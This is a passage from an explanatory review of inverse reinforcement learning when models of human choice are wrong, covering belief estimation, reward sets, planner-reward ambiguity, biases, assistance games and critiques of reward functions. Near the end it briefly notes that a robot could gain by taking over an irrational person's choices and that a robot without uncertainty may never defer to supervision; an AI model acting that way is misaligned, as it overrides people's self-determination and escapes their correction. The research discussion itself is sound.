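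They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. The ten players generally didn't compensate properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and used it to infer the pad's location. The estimate steadily improved as the researchers moved their assumed model from near-optimal play towards the players' actual behaviour.

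These findings don't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, because the observer in each experiment knew everything about the reward except one number, so no shaping term could absorb the error. Skalse and Abate object that identifiable rewards are rare in practice, and that a small difference between two sets of weights can still reverse the ranking of policies. Both objections are fair, but an observer who knows the right features is in a situation close to the one Hong and colleagues describe. The risk from a slightly wrong model of the person therefore depends heavily on how much the observer already knows about the reward.

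### Fitting the person's beliefs

One way to reduce the mismatch is to estimate what the person believes. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that people act almost optimally for the world as they imagine it. The observer first records people performing tasks with known rewards, then searches for the transition probabilities that make the recorded actions most likely when substituted into the soft Bellman equations. These probabilities estimate the person's beliefs, and the observer can use them in place of the true transitions to infer the reward in a new task.

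A single known task isn't enough to identify what a person believes their actions do. If they steer towards only one target, the belief that every action leads straight to it explains anything they do. Using several tasks with different targets rules out that explanation. Researchers can also assume that the person expects only outcomes that some action could really produce, as when someone confuses one control with another.

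Reddy and colleagues gave an agent in a simulated grid world false beliefs about what its moves would do. Standard maximum causal entropy inference failed to learn a useful reward from the agent's behaviour, but the same algorithm learned accurate rewards when the researchers first estimated the agent's beliefs and supplied them to the algorithm. Estimating beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

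They also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander with nine landing sites. The players' estimated beliefs corresponded to a slower game than the real one, which fits their tendency to act as if gravity were weaker. The researchers then built an assistant that inferred where each player expected an action to take the spacecraft, and chose the action that would really take it there. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

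This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that the players held them. Slow reactions could also make someone play as if the game were slower. The assistant cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might help any beginner. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't compare the estimates with the players' actual beliefs. In the human study, they also inferred where players wanted to go next, not their rewards.

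Neuroscientists have developed a related approach for animals, which often have to act on incomplete information. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, assume that an animal chooses the best actions according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong. They test the approach on a virtual task in which an agent sees a "firefly" flash, then has to travel to where it was and stop. The agent can only estimate its own speed and position, so its behaviour depends on both what it wants and how much noise it expects.

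The method first trains a neural network to act well under every combination of rewards and beliefs in a chosen family. Researchers can then adjust the combination until it best predicts the recorded actions, without solving the planning problem again each time. Daptardar and colleagues note that estimating rewards and beliefs together is generally an ill-posed problem, and their approach works by limiting both to a few parameters. They recovered the settings of simulated agents to within the error they expected from the amount of data, but those agents belonged to the chosen family by construction, and a real animal may not.

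Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in a 2021 study, cited by Hong and colleagues, that an observer who knows how a demonstrator is irrational can sometimes infer the reward better than from an optimal demonstrator. Suppose an agent passes up 1 point now for a prize two steps later. If it always chooses the best option and has a discount factor of 0.98, the observer learns only that the prize is worth more than 1.04 points. If the observer knows that the agent halves a reward's value for each step of delay, the same choice shows that the prize is worth more than 4 points. They also found that a wrong model of the bias can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

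### Options the person never considered

Freedman and colleagues tested how a robot's errors about a person's available options affect its performance, using four simulated 20-by-20 grids where an agent could cross lava on the way to a goal. For each type of error, they ran 24 cases in which a simulated person chose the best path from one set and a robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another. They then measured how much worse the robot performed than it would have with the right set.

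The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the robot's belief usually didn't change enough to alter its plan. Errors can also cancel when the person would choose the same path from either of two sets. If assuming the larger set when the smaller is true causes a loss, then assuming the smaller when the larger is true brings an equal gain. A wrong assumption can bring a gain because even a correct inference from one choice is uncertain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally likely. That doesn't help an observer who always errs in the same direction, for instance by assuming that people notice everything on the shelf.

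The largest losses came when the best option was unavailable to the person, and the person's set of options and the robot's assumed set each contained paths missing from the other. These losses were up to ten times the maximum for the most similar types of error. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst one in the robot's assumed set, and the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

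A more realistic error was also harmful. In a fifth grid, the simulated person took the word "goal" literally and considered only paths that ended there. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. Its inferences were badly wrong, and it lost 0.67 points by acting on them, compared with the 2 points that reaching the goal was worth.

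### Keeping every reward within a stated distance

The methods so far replace one model of how people choose with a better one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without such a model. The observer states only how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best possible return, and keeps every reward that is consistent with those limits. If d_k is the occupancy measure of demonstrator k, scaled to sum to 1, and ε_k is the stated limit, a reward r stays in the set when

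max_d Σ_s,a r(s,a) d(s,a) − Σ_s,a r(s,a) d_k(s,a) ≤ ε_k for every k.

The maximum is over every occupancy measure that some policy can achieve. The rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale. Each demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of possible rewards can shrink but not grow. If the stated limits are correct, the set contains the true reward.

For example, a cyclist might ride through the park on 80 per cent of trips and along the street on the other 20 per cent. If the park is better by x, the cyclist loses an average of 0.2x per trip by sometimes taking the street. If the street is better by x, the average loss is 0.8x. With the average loss limited to 0.1, the park can be better by at most 0.5 and the street by at most 0.125. A maximum-entropy fit would give a single value that favours the park, while this method also allows for a slight preference for the street.

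That caution is useful when the errors aren't random. The cyclist who believes in the roadworks loses an average of 0.73 points per ride. Any limit on the loss above that, on the same scale, keeps the true reward in the set even if the observer doesn't know why the cyclist takes the detour, whereas a maximum-entropy fit can only account for the detour as a preference.

Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the rewards under which the truly optimal policy is best, in either of two situations. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small stated limit. In the second, no demonstrator needs to be good, but together they must reveal every seriously wrong reward, and the limits must be nearly exact. Loose limits are safe but rule out few rewards. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where the set becomes arbitrarily accurate while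 a maximum-entropy estimate keeps a fixed error, because the estimate gives high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often.

The experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Demonstrators who didn't know about a portal walked as if it weren't there. For each fitted reward, the table shows how far the policy optimal under that reward fell short of the best return, so lower is better.

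| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Reward set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new one knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

None of the demonstrators in the last two rows was close to optimal, and adding more of them barely helped the maximum-entropy fit because they all walked past most of the portals. In a second test, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The fitted score ranked the correct sequence of tool calls above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy and 50 per cent for guessing.

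The comparison is limited because every policy is optimal under a constant reward, which would therefore score a perfect zero in the table. A constant reward also belongs to every such set. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy that they assume to be much worse. The maximum-entropy fit didn't use this extra information.

The method also moves the risk of misspecification to the stated limits. If the park were better by 0.8, the cyclist's street rides would lower the reward by 0.16, and a limit of 0.1 would exclude the true reward. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on a separate test. An engineer training a robot can run such a test, but an observer who wants to learn what a person values has no independent score to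 use.

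## Separating what people want from how they choose

An observer can correct for a false belief or a wrong discount factor only if they know which mistake to look for. A more ambitious observer would learn the person's planner along with the reward. The planner is the procedure, biases included, that turns a reward into behaviour. We can write it as a function p that takes a reward r and returns a policy π, so p(r) = π. The observer sees π and has to find both p and r.

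Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour can separate what people want from how they choose, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

### Four explanations of the same rides

Suppose a cyclist always takes the quiet lane home. Any reward is compatible with this behaviour, because there is a planner that returns "ride by the lane" whatever the reward is. Behaviour therefore constrains only the pair of planner and reward, and very different pairs fit it perfectly.

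| How the cyclist chooses | What the cyclist wants | Route a helper should choose |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best route | Quiet | The lane |
| Picks the worst route | Traffic | The main road |
| Does whatever is most rewarding at that moment | To do exactly what they already do | The lane |
| Takes the lane regardless | Nothing | Any route |

Watching a person in a second environment can often narrow down their reward when the planner is known, but it may not help when the planner is unknown. A cyclist who tries to minimize −r behaves exactly like one who tries to maximize r, in every city and at every discount factor.

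In the soft Bellman equations, reversing the signs of both the reward and the temperature λ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, as does doubling both. Anyone who fits the model assumes that λ is positive.

A helper can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about the helper's regret, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible. Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. If the planner is unrestricted, the helper can't rule out that reward by observing the person's behaviour.

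### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. Any pair that fits therefore contains a full description of the policy and can't be much simpler than it.
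2. "Do this whatever the reward" needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. So does "reward this person for doing what they do". These pairs are about as simple as any that fit.
3. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes very little code, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the intended one.
4. The intended pair is probably more complex than the policy, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

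The first three steps are proved for programming languages in which these operations are short, but the fourth is a conjecture. One piece of evidence for it comes from experiments in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and the intended pair would have to specify how much of each price was bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person's answer can depend on the order of the questions.

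The argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, because if the conjecture is false, the intended pair ties with the others and simplicity still doesn't select it. A better objection is that pairs that are "about as simple" can still differ enough to matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of code halves an explanation's probability, so if reversing the signs took ten bits, the reversed pair would be about a thousand times less probable. But this gap is a poor basis for deciding what someone wants, because its size and direction depend on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for minimising could favour the reversed pair.

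Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting the program's running time doesn't solve the problem. A limit on the reward's complexity still allows the explanation that the cyclist wants nothing, and a limit on the planner's complexity still allows the explanation that the cyclist wants to do exactly what they do. Requiring the reward and planner to be equally complex excludes both explanations, but allows mixtures that use one in some states and the other elsewhere.

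### Assumptions that could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them would let an observer infer the rest from data.

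One possible assumption is that different people plan in the same way. This rules out the planner that ignores the reward, because under that planner everyone in the same situation would do the same thing, yet two cyclists can take different routes. It doesn't rule out the reversed pair, since reversing the planner and everyone's rewards together leaves their behaviour unchanged.

The observer can rule out the reversal only with at least one task where the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes several methods that use such tasks to estimate a person's temperature or beliefs. One method estimated drivers' expertise by assuming they didn't want to hit obstacles. This assumption is also normative, although hardly anyone would dispute it.

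Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming resource rationality, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A habit then makes sense as a way to avoid the effort of planning. The reversed pair becomes implausible because it describes someone who works hard to find the worst route. The assumption is less useful for ruling out a cyclist who simply values each action for its own sake, since choosing that way takes almost no effort. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. They also objected to explaining biases as optimal for our ancestors' environment, because this assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

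Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand that only one unlikely hand can beat, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if we know what the program's variables represent, and in a brain we would first have to find out which activity represents the cards. Asking Alice is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it we have to assume something about how what she says relates to what she wants.

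### Temptation and ignorance

A more direct approach is to model particular biases explicitly and estimate their strength from the data. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, where a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value.

Such a discounter can change their mind along the way. Let k = 1, and suppose a diner values doughnuts at 4 points and a meal at a vegetarian café at 10. When the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café six, the doughnuts are worth 4/4 = 1 and the café 10/7 = 1.43, so the diner sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth 4 and the café only 10/4 = 2.5, so the diner goes in.

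Evans and colleagues call a diner naive if the diner doesn't foresee this. A sophisticated diner foresees it and may take a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route takes eight steps, the café is worth 10/9 = 1.11 at the start, still better than the doughnuts.

Their observer starts with a uniform prior over the diner's rewards, beliefs, discount strength and temperature, and over whether the diner is naive, is sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer which combinations best explain the diner's movements. In one test, the diner ate doughnuts on two trips out of three and took the long way round to the café on the other. The model gave a probability of 59 per cent that the diner preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

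These trips were invented, so Evans and colleagues had no true preference to check the model's answer against and compared it with human judgments. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 per cent thought that the diner preferred the café, which is indistinguishable from an even split in a sample of that size. Another experiment supports the model better. People wrote their own explanations of a single trip, and the three most common kinds were also the three most likely under the model. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both cases. When a separate group of 120 people learned that the diner knew the area and had chosen the café before, they rated temptation highest.

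Using human judges as the standard relies on normative assumptions that people share. It also prevents the model from correcting errors that the judges share, and Evans and colleagues describe finding a different standard as a priority.

Optimism is another bias that can help an observer who knows about it infer rewards. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids two rewards near a dangerous hole, while an over-optimistic agent heads for the larger one, showing the observer which reward is larger.

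### Learning the planner with a neural network

People may have biases that nobody has thought to write down. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A model that allows only for random noise can't distinguish these explanations.

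One approach trains a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward and returning a policy. Once the network plans as the demonstrator does, the observer can hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the network's policy matches the observed behaviour.

The tests used random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that gave or took away reward. The six simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version that chose its moves by the softmax rule.

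They tried two ways around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The first trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards of 1,000 more. The second trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then fitted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows the share of the maximum return earned by a policy that was optimal for the inferred reward.

| Planner | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
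|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained to plan noisily | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network fitted with the rewards, starting from optimal planning | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network fitted with the rewards, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning algorithm, assuming near-optimal choices | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

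Without known rewards or a bias towards optimal planning, the inferred rewards were almost useless, as the theorem suggests. With either, learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong planner. The gains over assuming a noisy planner were largest for the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the network trained on known rewards scored about 99 per cent, compared with 74 to 77 per cent under that assumption.

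Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact algorithm scored 98.1 per cent and the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9. The exact algorithm also scored higher for every biased demonstrator without noise, but it did badly on most of the noisy ones, so the conclusion depends on the observer having roughly the right model of the noise. A more accurate network would still need an assumption to break the tie. The method also assumes that the demonstrator plans in the same way on every task, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption, since people may have different habits for different kinds of problem.

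Recent work lets the planner change while the reward stays the same. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot collects ordinary demonstrations, then asks for more while directing the person's attention to features that the first set left unclear. It fits one reward to both sets but lets the level of rationality for each feature differ between them. The researchers chose these levels using simulated human feedback, so the levels may not match how real people direct their attention.

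*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who is still learning how to get what they want. It assumes either that the person's average loss from inexperience shrinks to zero or that their choices approach the softmax rule. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases. Both papers assume that what the person wants doesn't change as their attention or skill improves.

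### Unlimited data, and one task at a time

Paul Christiano made a related argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including their answer to any question. The "easy" problem, which Christiano considers wide open, is to work out from this table some reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

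More data can't help, because the table already predicts the person perfectly. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine do what that person would have done. To do better, the machine must know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and predictive accuracy doesn't show which those are. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair". Even a complete science of the mind might not supply one. The most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's values. Or cognitive science might show that the question has no well-defined answer.

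This difficulty is much smaller in narrow tasks. A simple model of errors is roughly right for someone driving from one place to another, and Christiano thinks inverse reinforcement learning works well enough there. It probably wouldn't work well enough for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have consequences far outside any simple domain.

Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, another of Christiano's essays, develops the distinction between ambitious and narrow learners. An ambitious learner infers what a person wants in the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it after the person's death. It has to answer questions on which people are unsure or inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. A narrow learner infers, for example, that the user wants to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and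 helps with that, correcting only errors the user would recognise. It can also tolerate more ambiguity in the reward, as long as the circumstances stay the same.

The drawback of the narrow approach is that a capable machine could make much better long-term plans than any person, and short-term goals may not be enough to judge them. Christiano replies that people have some clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems and coming to understand what they want. A machine could pursue these with all its ability and leave the final questions to people, perhaps helping them deliberate with fewer errors. It would still have to learn what "control" means well enough to avoid leaving people in control in name only, but that is a smaller task than working out what someone wants for the distant future.

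### When the person is teaching

So far the demonstrators have mostly acted as if nobody were learning from them. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treat the problem as a game between a person who knows the reward and a robot that doesn't. Both players receive the person's reward, so if the robot learns that the person wants coffee, it tries to get them coffee instead of getting coffee for itself. Researchers now often call such games assistance games.

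In their example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple, and only the person knows θ. The person first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they get 1 point, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then concludes that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

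Making one of each is better when 1 + 50 is more than 92 times the value of the preferred item, which happens when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert acting alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A good teacher therefore violates the assumption that demonstrations are optimal, even when the robot relies on it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid, where the robot used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while a teaching demonstration also visited other rewarding places. Across 500 randomly generated rewards, teaching gave the robot a more accurate estimate of the reward and a better policy. Teaching worked best when the robot's model assumed a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrations. If the model assumes perfect demonstrations,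 the robot can't distinguish between the many rewards that make the same path optimal. If it assumes random ones, the robot learns nothing from them. The teacher was an algorithm designed around the robot's inference method, so the experiment shows what good teaching can achieve, not that people teach this way.

Cooperation gives the person a reason to be informative, but the robot still needs a model of how they choose. The original game assumes that the person knows their reward, that the reward never changes, and that both players can coordinate perfectly on the best pair of strategies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that we can't program people to follow such a strategy. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve the game that doesn't require the person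 to be rational. In their solutions, the person still taught the robot. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets both players learn over repeated rounds and guarantees that together they approach a fixed fraction of the best joint score, provided the person follows the paper's learning algorithm.

A robot that expects to be taught can also read too much into ordinary behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports alignment researchers' concern that such robots may be more sensitive to a wrong assumption about whether the person means to teach. On the grid, if someone simply walks to the best place, the robot might conclude that nowhere else is worth visiting, because a teacher would have pointed out any other good places.

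Even if a robot correctly inferred a person's reward and planner, that wouldn't settle how it should help them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot maximising an irrational person's reward gains by taking over their choices, even if only to make them choose perfectly. They add that their framework cannot represent self-determination.

### Whether there is a reward to recover

All these approaches assume that the person has a reward, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a reward function can fully represent what people value. One problem is that it scores each step using only the current state and action, while the value of keeping a promise depends on what someone said earlier. Including the promise in the state solves this, but the designer has to know in advance which parts of the past matter. A utility function over whole histories avoids that difficulty but is even harder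 to identify. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, they may like apples more or value that exact sequence of purchases.

People may also be unable to compare some options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person might not prefer either option or consider them equally good. If the two were exactly equal, a small pay rise in one country should make the person prefer it, but someone who can't compare them may still have no preference. An observer using the softmax rule would see an even split between the options before and after the pay rise, and would conclude that the person didn't value the extra money.

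*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that a fully rational person with two competing utilities can look irrational when forced to choose between options the utilities rank differently. The apparent noise varies from one choice to another, so a single temperature can't describe it. This is dangerous because, as the paper also shows, a robot that sees the person as error-prone and has no uncertainty of its own will never defer to their supervision.

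Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons. In their three-stage model, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then decides. A weighted sum of features has some of this structure, but it assumes that the person can always weigh the standards against each other. It also requires features that can be measured, which is difficult for a standard such as helpfulness, because judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do.

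*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people generate preferences as they need them, from memory, social context and a sense of who they are, and that rational choice is one of the norms they learn. It argues that this theory explains everything reward-based theories do with fewer assumptions. That isn't strong evidence by itself, because a theory that can treat any pattern of choice as a learned norm will fit almost any behaviour, as will an unrestricted planner and reward. The claim that preferences depend on context matters more for inverse reinforcement learning because, if it is true, a reward inferred from someone's behaviour at work might not apply at home.

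Other critics focus on how AI developers use preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current methods for training language models on human feedback treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games both derive what a machine should do from what people do. It grants that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other approaches, but objects that they still optimise for a fixed model of the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann also object to deriving "ought" from "is", but conclude that researchers should state the missing assumption openly.

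The best defence of rewards is that they are useful summaries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an enormous list of someone's comparisons between possible futures would be more faithful than a reward, but note that it would give almost no guidance in a new situation. Rawat and Rust add that a model which only describes past behaviour can predict the effects of some policies, given enough variation in the data, but can't show whether people would be better off under them. Economists need to know people's preferences to judge that, and they accept the assumption of rationality to infer them.

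But predicting behaviour and judging welfare require different assumptions. If we reversed the signs of both the planner and the rewards in the Danish study of car taxes, the model would predict exactly the same purchases, but we would conclude that the reform made most citizens worse off. Only the assumption that people generally buy the cars they want rules out this reversed model. That assumption is reasonable for cars, because buyers routinely weigh price against size and running costs.

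Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit reward learning to narrow tasks and to situations where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For general-purpose assistants, they propose that the people affected agree on standards for what a good assistant does. Such an assistant would still have to infer what its user was trying to do in each task.
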